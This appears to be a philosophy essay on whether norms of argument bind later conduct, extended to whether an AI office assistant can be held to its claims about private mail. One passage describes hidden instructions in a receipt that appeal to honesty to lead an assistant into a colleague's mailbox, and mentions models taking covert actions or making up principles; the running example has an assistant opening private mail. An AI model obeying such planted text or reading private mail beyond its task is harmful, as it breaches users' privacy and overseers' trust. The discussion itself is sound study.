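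Habermas concedes in "Discourse Ethics", the central essay of his 1990 book, that it is by no means self-evident that rules which are unavoidable in argument also regulate action outside it. People who argue may have to respect one another as competent and equal partners, assume that the others are truthful, and cooperate with them. But he says these rules could stop binding them when they leave the argument, and anyone who claims the rules still apply needs a separate justification. He criticises Apel for trying to derive basic moral norms directly from the presuppositions of argument.

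Habermas's own solution is that the rules of discourse and the norms justified under them apply in different settings. This is roughly how a courtroom works. The rules that both sides must speak and that neither may interrupt apply during the hearing, while the judgment applies afterwards because it is about conduct outside the court. Similarly, the rules of discourse might apply only to the discussion about letters, while the norm people justify there applies in Clara's office.

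This seems the best answer to the objection, although it makes the result depend on the derivation of U. It also changes what Anna and Ben accepted by arguing. They accepted a procedure for testing norms, and any duty to leave the letter alone comes from a norm that has passed, or would pass, the test.

Habermas's whole general theory of communication still depends on the claim that commitments made in speech extend into the actions that follow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. For example, if Clara asks Ben not to touch her letters and he says "All right", he has committed himself to leaving them alone. The encyclopedia also reports the philosopher Joseph Heath's objection that people can understand a claim about what is right without accepting the reasons for it. Ben could understand Clara's request and refuse it. If he agrees, he is bound by that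 agreement, which is much more specific than the rules he accepted by arguing.

Albrecht Wellmer, another German philosopher in this tradition, goes further than Habermas's concession. In *Ethik und Dialog* (1986), he argues that the unavoidable norms of argument are norms of rationality, not moral norms, because they concern arguments no matter who makes them, while we have moral obligations to people even when their arguments are bad.

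On Wellmer's view, Anna has to consider a good objection even when a dishonest colleague raises it. She also owes Clara some privacy, even if Clara argues for it badly or never joins the discussion. A duty not to suppress relevant arguments doesn't explain why Anna owes Clara privacy, and it doesn't determine whom Anna must argue with or when she may stop. If Wellmer is right, Anna's moral duties don't end with the meeting, because they never came from its rules.

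Apel's defenders can answer that arguments and people are hard to separate. Anyone might have an objection that nobody else has thought of, so a rule to hear every argument requires respect for every possible speaker. This respect is narrow. It gives Anna a reason to let Clara speak, because Clara might be right, but not to leave Clara's letters alone.

### How far Apel and Kettner can extend the rules

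Apel anticipates the scope objection and accepts part of it. He grants that pure argument, in which only reasons count, is an idealisation, and that in ordinary life people also bargain, threaten and look after their own interests. But he denies that argument is one activity among others, like chess, because when people dispute a claim made in any other activity, they can find out who is right only by arguing. Someone who asks whether an ethical norm is binding already wants an answer based on reasons, and so has accepted the standard that the answer must meet.

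This is a strong reply to Ben if he tries to justify opening the letter. He can't accept argument in meetings but exempt his own justification from it. However, the reply shows only that his act is open to review by argument, not that it breaks a rule of argument. In the same way, a court can judge a burglary even though the burglar broke no rule of courtroom procedure. So opening the letter must be wrong because of some further norm, as Habermas thought.

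Apel also doesn't want people to behave everywhere as they would in an ideal discussion. He calls it utopian in the bad sense for a politician to assume that a rival state will follow the norms of discourse. Two negotiators at a disarmament conference might both sincerely accept those norms, but neither can know that the other does, and each is responsible for a country that would suffer if the other cheated. They may therefore have to act strategically. Apel thinks they still have a long-term duty to bring real conditions closer to the ideal so that people can argue honestly, for instance by protecting public debate and replacing power politics with talks.

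Kettner's revision suggests two ways to extend the norms beyond argument. The first starts from the fact that people act for reasons even when nobody questions them. Ben opens the letter because the work is urgent, and he takes this to be a good reason. If Clara challenges him, they will have to weigh his reason against others, and so will be arguing. The same reasons therefore count in the meeting and in the office, which makes the two less separate than a chess game and the walk home. But Ben could act for a bad reason without breaking any rule of argument, so this only repeats the point that others can ask him to defend what he did.

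Kettner's requirement that argument stay open extends the norms further. If an authority outside the discussion decided which people, subjects or occasions to exclude, the participants could no longer see the result as the outcome of reasons. The requirement also applies over time, because someone may later find a new objection to a conclusion that everybody accepts today. Kettner infers that people share a responsibility to keep argument open wherever they can.

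This responsibility would hardly make sense if it ended with the meeting. If Ben threatened Anna in the car park so that she never raised the matter again, he would be interfering with the argument even though nobody was arguing at the time. Some norms of argument therefore seem to apply between discussions, including norms against threats, censorship, punishing critics, and perhaps reading people's letters to find out who plans to object. But if Ben reads Clara's letter only for her travel dates, he needn't be interfering with anybody's ability to argue.

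Kettner accepts a limit of this kind. He distinguishes the thin morality built into argument from a wider ethos of habitually following the norms of argument in the rest of life. He recommends that ethos, but calls it a particular moral stance "contingent on the former but not implied by it". In *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, he adds that the thin morality gives people reason to prefer moral systems that allow criticism of their own basic beliefs to those that forbid it. It can't rank all the systems that allow criticism. For example, a staff code that kept letters private and one that let colleagues read them could both be open to discussion.

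### A property right from a debate

The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wrote his doctorate under Habermas, used the same kind of argument to reach a much larger conclusion. In *A Theory of Socialism and Capitalism* (1989) and later work, he tried to show that nobody can consistently argue against a libertarian right to own oneself. The core of his reasoning is this:

1. Arguing requires a body, because people have to speak, listen and think.
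2. Someone who argues wants others to agree freely, so each participant must leave the others in control of their own bodies.
3. By arguing, the participants therefore recognise one another's exclusive right to control their own bodies, which is self-ownership.
4. Anyone who argues against self-ownership falls into a performative contradiction.
5. Self-ownership is therefore a justified norm for everyone.

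Hoppe also defends private property in things outside the body, but the scope objection already applies to self-ownership. Robert Murphy and Gene Callahan made it in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* in 2006. They argue that Hoppe has shown at most that participants must treat one another as self-owners during the debate, and only of the body parts that a debate requires. People can argue without legs, so someone who argues that another person doesn't own his legs hasn't contradicted himself in Hoppe's sense.

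Conscription shows a large gap in Hoppe's argument. Suppose Ben argues that the state may call up every adult for a year of military service. He lets Anna speak, answers her objections and wants her free agreement. Both control their own bodies throughout the discussion, and Ben is proposing that the state should control them for a year afterwards. He may well be wrong, but making that proposal doesn't undermine his own act of arguing.

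| | What a debate requires | What self-ownership claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Control until the debate ends | A right for life |
| Body | The parts needed to speak, listen and think | The whole body |
| People | Those taking part | Everybody |
| Relation | Being left in control | Having a right to that control |

Each row contains a gap that Hoppe needs a further premise to close. The gap in the last row would remain even in a debate that never ended. A prisoner and a guard who lets him speak can argue without agreeing on who has rightful authority over the prisoner. They only need to rely on his ability to speak.

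A defender of Hoppe can reply that the rule "you own your body until the debate ends" looks arbitrary, and that any rule about what happens afterwards would need a justification, which people can give only by arguing. Anna can reasonably ask Ben why control should pass to the state when the discussion ends. But he can try to answer, perhaps by describing a threat of invasion, and she then has to show that his answer is bad. Once she needs a substantive argument against conscription, the performative contradiction is no longer enough to support self-ownership.

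Apel's position withstands some of these objections better. His norm requires arguers to recognise other people as equal partners in argument, which is closer to what argument needs than a property right is. It also covers everyone who could take part, present or absent. There is still a gap between the debate and later conduct, though Kettner's requirement of openness partly closes it. Murphy and Callahan's objection is strongest against treating a condition of debate as a complete rule for life afterwards, and much weaker against a rule that protects people's ability to return to the argument.

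### Norms that come with acting at all

The scope objection works because people can stop arguing. Constitutivists try to avoid it by starting from agency, the capacity to act for reasons, which people can't give up so easily. They hold that some norms belong to agency itself and therefore bind every agent.

Christine Korsgaard developed the best-known version in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009). A house that doesn't keep out the rain is a bad house by a standard that comes from what houses are for, and she argues that actions also have a standard of their own. People have many conflicting impulses, and in her view a movement counts as someone's action only if the whole person is its source. To achieve this unity, people have to act on principles they could will as laws. Korsgaard thinks this commits them to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, and through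 it to valuing humanity in others.

If Korsgaard's argument works, it solves Anna and Ben's scope problem. Neither is arguing in Clara's office, but whoever opens the letter is acting, so the norms of agency apply. The argument from agency to respect for other people is long and controversial, and a critic may accept that actions need some unity but deny that they need morality. Even if the argument succeeds up to that point, another objection remains.

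David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) objects to deriving norms from agency. Suppose Korsgaard convinces Ben that he can't count as an agent unless he accepts certain norms. Ben may answer that he doesn't care whether he counts as an agent and is happy to be a *shmagent*, somebody much like an agent but without the aim that gives rise to the norms. To move him, Korsgaard would have to give him a reason to be an agent, and that reason can't come from the rules of agency without assuming the point in dispute.

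Trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of what it is to play chess. If so, someone who moves the pieces with no interest in checkmate isn't really playing. But this gives her no reason to try for checkmate unless she already has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency, so even if an aim is part of what it is to be an agent, that gives someone no reason to pursue it unless she already has a reason to be an agent.

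Luca Ferrero replied in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009) that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the widest jurisdiction, because every ordinary pursuit, including chess and arguing, is a way of exercising agency. It is also closed, because someone who asks whether to remain an agent is weighing reasons and so is still exercising agency. Ben can leave a chess game and then consider whether to return, but he can't do the same with agency, and even deciding to end his life would be an exercise of it.

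This is a good answer to a shmagent who stands outside agency and asks for a reason to come in. It doesn't fully answer Enoch, who holds that a norm can be inescapable without having authority. A prisoner whose guards never let him stop playing chess might still reasonably ask why he should care about checkmate. Ferrero's defenders will say the comparison fails because the prisoner has other standards by which to judge the game. If there are no standards outside agency, asking for a further reason may not make sense. The dispute then depends on whether people ought to meet a demand because nobody can coherently refuse it.

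Olof Leffler has developed a newer version of the worry that doesn't require anyone to opt out of agency. He grants that it may be self-defeating for an agent to try to become a shmagent. But some of us might already be shmagents, able to plan, talk and pursue goals without the particular features from which a constitutivist derives the norms. Ferrero's argument would not apply to such people, because it shows that agents can't question agency from outside it. Leffler is asking who counts as an agent if agency requires something as demanding as Korsgaard's self-unification. Constitutivists could use a less demanding notion of agency that covers everyone who pursues goals, but it is harder to derive moral norms from it.

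### Is argument as inescapable as agency?

Argument shares one of the two features of agency that Ferrero identifies. It is closed in roughly the way that agency is, because if Ben asks whether he has good reason to argue, he has already begun to argue, as step 5 of Apel's reasoning implies. Apel needs this closure to defeat a sceptic who wants to debate the matter.

Argument covers fewer activities than agency does. Ben can water the plants, drive home and open a letter without arguing with anybody, so he is an agent in many cases where he is not obviously an arguer. He can also easily refuse to answer Anna, though that may be rude.

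Apel's defenders have two ways to apply the norms of argument more widely. Kettner points out that someone who has learned to argue with others can also argue alone, by thinking of objections and answering them. If Ben considers whether urgency justifies opening the letter, he takes both sides in turn. This extends the norms to private deliberation, but people do many things without deliberating, and Ben can weigh his own reasons without giving Clara any chance to reply.

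Habermas relies on language instead. In "Discourse Ethics", he imagines a sceptic who refuses to argue so that nobody can catch him in a contradiction. Habermas answers that the sceptic still lives among people he communicates with, and can't leave that shared life except through suicide or serious mental illness. According to the encyclopedia article, his wider theory is that societies like ours depend on communication, speakers make claims that others may question, and people have no practical alternative to speaking. This necessity is weak, because it rests on facts about modern societies, and Habermas's account of the rules could be mistaken.

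This reply shows that Ben can't avoid dealing with people who may ask him for reasons, but not that he has a duty to answer every time. Much of speech consists of greetings, jokes and requests that nobody questions. Argument is much harder to escape than chess, because disputes arise everywhere and people need some way to settle them without force, but it is easier to escape than agency, because anyone can leave a particular argument and go on acting.

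Kettner also answers Enoch directly. He says that someone who doesn't mind contradicting himself performatively loses his standing as an equal in argument. For anyone untroubled by this, Kettner adds that if people generally allowed such contradictions, they would no longer have an impartial way to resolve conflicting claims, and he thinks nobody could have a good reason to accept that loss.

But one person's breach doesn't destroy the practice. Ben can argue honestly at most meetings, want everybody else to do the same, and cheat when it suits him. He would keep the benefits of argument without always following its rules, like Apel's bargainer, who supports the law and plans to break it. Kettner can say that Ben could not justify his policy to others. That may well be true, but if Ben is content to cheat, he is unlikely to try to justify it.

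### What people owe and what they do

Suppose that all these objections fail and that, by arguing, Anna and Ben did come under a norm against opening Clara's letter. Either of them might still open it, since a norm can bind people without motivating them to follow it.

Apel makes this distinction in a note to his essay. Critics had objected that people still have to decide for or against reason, so no argument could give reason a final foundation. He replies that the decision determines only whether people follow the norm, not whether it is valid. If he is right, everyone in the office could break the norm without refuting his argument, so we can't use the argument's soundness to estimate how many of them would.

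According to Habermas (1998), someone may see that a moral norm is justified and still lack the will to follow it. Religious moralities had supplied further motives, such as the hope of salvation, which an appeal to reasons alone doesn't replace. Legal penalties can supply some of the missing motivation, because they work even on people whom the reasons don't motivate. Apel likewise insists that a responsible politics needs enforceable law.

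Korsgaard's view ties recognising a reason more closely to acting on it. If agents unify themselves by acting on principles, recognising a reason should move them to the extent that they act as unified, rational people. But her theory also has to allow for defective action, because otherwise nobody could do wrong. We can therefore infer from it how Anna will act if she meets the standards of agency. Whether she will meet them this afternoon, when she is tired and short of time, depends on facts about her that no argument about agency contains.

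A norm that binds everyone who argues would also not help Clara much in predicting which of the two will open the letter. Anna and Ben defended opposite positions, but both argued, so the norm would bind them both. What each of them said about letters would be better evidence, and what they did the last time they were alone with one would be better still. If the norm is valid, it entitles Clara to ask either of them for an explanation afterwards.

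## Whether a language model can be bound by what it says

Clara can ask Anna to explain herself because Anna spoke at the meeting and is still there afterwards. The office assistant also argued that private mail is off limits. Even if the scope objection fails and the norms of argument extend to everyday conduct, they would bind the assistant only if it can have commitments.

### Brandom's scorekeeping

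In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom treats assertion as a move in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts a claim is committed to it and to whatever follows from it, including consequences she hasn't noticed. She also allows others to repeat the claim and refer challengers back to her, and she must give reasons when they do. If she has none, she loses her entitlement to the claim and others should no longer rely on her word, but she is still committed to it until she withdraws it.

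In Hamblin's dialogue games, the rules determine a single commitment store for each speaker. In Brandom's game, the participants keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements, and their scores may differ. Suppose the assistant claims that an assistant must not read private mail. The colleague, whose mailbox contains letters from her doctor, thinks this commits the assistant to leaving her mailbox shut. The manager thinks that a work mailbox isn't private, so on his score the claim doesn't cover hers. To settle the difference, they would have to argue about whether work mail is private.

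Claims about what someone must do also connect directly to action. On Brandom's view, a speaker who makes such a claim makes explicit their endorsement of a practical inference, here from "this is private mail" to "I shall leave it shut". If the assistant accepts that the mailbox is private and opens it anyway, it goes against an inference it has publicly endorsed. Apel tried to derive duties from the rules of discussion. This duty comes from the content of the claim, so it doesn't obviously lapse when the discussion ends.

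### The same claim in a new session

Suppose the assistant argues for privacy on Monday. On Tuesday a new session starts without Monday's transcript, and the assistant opens the mailbox. The colleague finds out and wants to hold it to what it said on Monday.

Lack of memory alone is not an excuse, since a person who forgets signing a lease is still bound by it. But her landlord can show her the signature, she can check that it is hers, and she is the one who loses the deposit if she breaks the lease. If the colleague pastes Monday's transcript into Tuesday's session and asks for an explanation, the assistant will probably apologise, but it might apologise just as readily for a forged transcript.

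Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, which can't serve the important functions of a sincere one. One of those functions is presumably to assure the injured person that the speaker will act differently. But the third session, on Wednesday, starts with no record of the claim or the apology.

To hold the assistant to its word, the colleague would need a lasting record of its claims, some assurance that the record is genuine, and a consequence that affects what the assistant does next. Her employer could arrange this by logging the assistant's positions, loading them into every new session, and restricting the assistant's access to mail if it breaks a commitment. Philosophers would still disagree about whether this was holding a speaker to its word or adjusting a machine.

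### The case against standing

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that when a person and a language model communicate, only the person keeps score. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for acting on it, and an output that nobody reads has no standing. On this view, a model's answer can be wrong, but the error isn't the model's own mistake because the model has undertaken no commitment. Fenoglio thinks that greater capability wouldn't change this. Having a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and no test of a system's abilities can show that it holds such a position.

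Experiments therefore can't refute this view. A language model already keeps score on Robinson and colleagues' debate platform, but Fenoglio could reply that the record matters only because people use it. If positions in the practice depend on how a community treats its speakers, it is harder to explain why people couldn't give models one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do this, and denies only that having the ability implies having the standing. The argument is therefore more convincing about the positions that exist today than about what models could become.

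In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Habermas's theory. Habermas holds that people who try to reach an understanding claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms, and that they mean it. Monti argues that these claims depend, respectively, on the speaker's relation to a natural world they experience, a social world they share with others as peers, and an inner life, and that chatbots lack all three relations. On this view, chatbots can perform like speakers without being communicative agents. They also can't reflect on their own rules and revise them, so if developers ban a word, the chatbot can't contest the ban.

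These arguments are less decisive for an assistant that acts as well as talks. People test one another's sincerity by comparing what they do with what they say. Monti argues that this test has no equivalent for language models because they have no inner states, but the colleague can compare the assistant's claims about mail with the log of what it opened. A match would not prove sincerity, but she would use the same kind of evidence to judge a person. Like the assistant, many employees can't change their employer's rules, and a model can easily write objections to a rule. Monti could answer that an employee's objections come from her own experience and may lead her to resign.

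According to *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in 2025 that current training produces "shallow alignment". In his view, it reinforces surface habits, such as refusing certain prompts or repeating safety phrases, but doesn't give models the normative reasoning they need when norms conflict in an unfamiliar case.

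Attackers can exploit such conflicts by hiding instructions in text that a model reads. One of the colleague's receipts might include a line stating that an honest travel report must draw on every available record, including her mailbox. An assistant that had only learned to refuse certain requests might follow the line because it appeals to honesty. Millière's charge is easier to test than Fenoglio's or Monti's. Models took fewer covert actions after OpenAI and Apollo Research trained them on principles, which suggests that training can change more than phrasing. However, a few of those models made up principles, which fits Millière's charge.

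### Adherence and mere conformity

Fleig-Goldstein accepts the criticism and argues that developers who want accountable systems should aim for more than good behaviour. A system conforms to a norm if its behaviour matches the norm, but it adheres to the norm only if it is also committed to it. This distinction gives four cases when applied to the mailbox.

| | Leaves the mailbox shut | Opens the mailbox |
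|---|---|---|
| Committed to respecting private mail | Deserves praise | Is open to blame |
| Not committed to it | Merely conforms | Is not competent enough to blame |

"Committed" means something different here than it does in a dialogue, because a system could be committed to a norm without ever having spoken about it. Fleig-Goldstein follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that committed agents are ready to criticise themselves, or accept criticism, when they fall short, and to try to do better. A tendency to do something isn't a commitment, and neither is a tendency to acquire that tendency. For example, someone who could easily get hooked on social media isn't thereby committed to scrolling.

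An engineer would still need a way to recognise commitment in a machine. Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers can read a model's beliefs and intentions from its internal states in the foreseeable future. The paper therefore proposes a behavioural criterion called meta-reflection, the capacity to keep pursuing an aim as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when one's internal limits change.

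Suppose the assistant usually reads every receipt, and the employer then halves the amount of text it can process. An assistant that can adapt its methods to keep respecting privacy might read only the hotel receipts, ask the colleague for the dates, or report that it can't find all the dates. If it opens the mailbox instead, its commitment fails under that limit. Repeating the test with other limits would show how strong the commitment is.

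The test is attractive because it can be run without first settling whether the assistant has a mind. But it may be too easy to pass. A chess program that switched to a less demanding search method whenever it lost memory would seem to pass the test as applied to the aim of winning, yet it has no obligation to anyone to win. Passing also wouldn't show that the assistant is bound by what it argued on Monday, since training could produce the same adherence in a model that had never taken part in a debate.

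### Partial speakers

*In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2023) proposes norms of conversation for artificial speakers without taking a position on whether such systems have minds. When an assistant answers a question about the weather in London with "It's raining", the paper classes the answer as an assertive, a kind of utterance that commits the speaker to the truth of what is said. The answer is true if it is raining in London, whatever is going on inside the system.

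This is a good reason to judge the assistant's statements by the norms we apply to human assertions, but it doesn't show that the assistant has any obligations. We also judge thermometers by their accuracy, even though they have no obligation to be accurate.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, explain what such devices lack. They argue that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and if those it interacts with can sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have tuned for correctness may meet it, but still fails the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions for sanctions in this account:

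1. Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgements. The third condition is the obstacle, because Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current models are conscious or care about anything. They give the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting errors and recalibrates itself after enough presses. It meets the first two conditions but still doesn't seem to assert the temperature.

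The third condition looks too strict if a speaker must meet it every time she asserts something. A dying witness may have nothing left to lose, but she can still assert who attacked her. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that she is the kind of being for whom things can be good or bad. The disagreement would then be about whether models have interests, which is no easier to settle than whether they can make assertions.

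Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate status, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like asserting, though she may only partly understand the word and may have little idea of what her listeners believe. Williams and Bayne think that current chatbots are capable of proto-assertion too. Unlike a thermometer, chatbots can defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and retract a claim when someone shows it to be unsupported.

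Retracting and defending are also moves in Hamblin's dialogue games, so a model can have a commitment store whether or not it fully asserts anything. Some philosophers deny that speech acts come in degrees. Williams and Bayne quote Green and Michel, who doubt that something could be partly a promise or a bet. Still, an intermediate status between asserting and not asserting fits the mixed evidence about models better than either extreme.

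It is less clear what a partial commitment would require. Parents correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but they don't accuse her of breaking her word. Perhaps the colleague could likewise correct the assistant and expect the correction to have some effect, but would not be entitled to resent what the assistant did.

### Who or what would be committed?

Even if the assistant's claim created a commitment, someone or something would have to be bound by it. The most literal candidate is the session that produced the speech, but that session no longer exists by the time the colleague complains.

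On the role-play account, the speaker is a character, which could reappear in later sessions. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. A character's promise within a story doesn't bind anyone outside it, though someone outside may still be responsible for the story's effects. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, by Voinea, Register and colleagues, compares chatbots with novels and video games to work out who, if anyone, is responsible when conversations lead users to harm themselves or others.

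The trained model lasts longer than a session, and its parameters influence behaviour in every session. It is therefore the natural thing to test for fresh-context carry-over, but it is poorly suited to holding commitments. On a single day, the same model may argue both sides of the mail question in thousands of conversations, often because someone assigned it a side. A single store of commitments from all those conversations would contain both the claim that an assistant must not read private mail and the claim that it may, and nobody could act consistently with both.

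A company is easier to hold responsible than a language model, because it has money and a reputation to lose. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the site gave the correct rule, which was that the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

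British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

In effect, the tribunal held Air Canada to its chatbot's statement, since the damages covered the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare. But the legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether a chatbot can assert or promise anything.

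Some philosophers would call Air Canada's chatbot a proxy. Williams and Bayne describe Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his young daughter to buy flour. The request is the father's even though his daughter speaks for him. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position, because no person decides what it will say.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that companies can't bear all of a chatbot's commitments. The paper's example is Alexa 2.0, an imaginary home assistant that keeps learning after it is sold. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But if the owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and later finds the dinner cold, Amazon can reply that the device isn't defective and still has to learn.

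In the oven case, nobody seems to be answerable to the owner for the failure. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap and thinks we should either broaden our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots or conclude that they don't really speak. Löhr prefers the first option.

The oven example is less convincing if customers don't have to accept the company's excuse. A law could make sellers liable for such failures, and Löhr accepts that new laws can close responsibility gaps. The oven's owner would then get compensation, though perhaps not what one speaker owes another. *Moffatt* resembles the chocolate order more than the oven, because the chatbot was describing the airline's own policy.

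The office assistant's statements could fall into either group. If it tells the colleague "I won't open your mail", she might reasonably take this as an assurance from her employer. She couldn't reasonably take a speech for privacy that way if the assistant gave it in a debate where a coin toss decided the sides.

### Prediction without standing

Philosophers are unlikely to settle these questions soon. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about what models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. The manager can still test whether the assistant's arguments predict how it handles a mailbox. Even Fenoglio accepts that a model may report reliably on its own workings, and denies only that these reports are commitments.

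In an invented example, an AI assistant leaves a colleague's mailbox shut in 97 of 100 tasks after arguing for privacy, and in 60 of 100 after arguing against it. A human assistant who has promised not to read the mail leaves it shut in 85 of 100. A manager who only wants to protect the mail should give the job to the AI assistant that argued for privacy, even if nothing it said can bind it. The human assistant broke her promise 15 times, and she owes the colleague an explanation each time.

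The theories of standing can still suggest useful experiments. Butlin and Viebahn's second condition, that a model is sensitive to others tracking its credibility, can be tested whether or not the model has interests. For example, the trust ratings in Shi and colleagues' repeated games may have been one reason many agents came to break fewer announcements.

An experimenter could randomly assign the office assistant a side to argue. In half of the runs, the experimenter would also warn it that the employer will compare its actions with its earlier claims and restrict its access if they conflict. If the side it argued affected its use of the mailbox more in those runs, the warning would have made its claims a better predictor of its actions.
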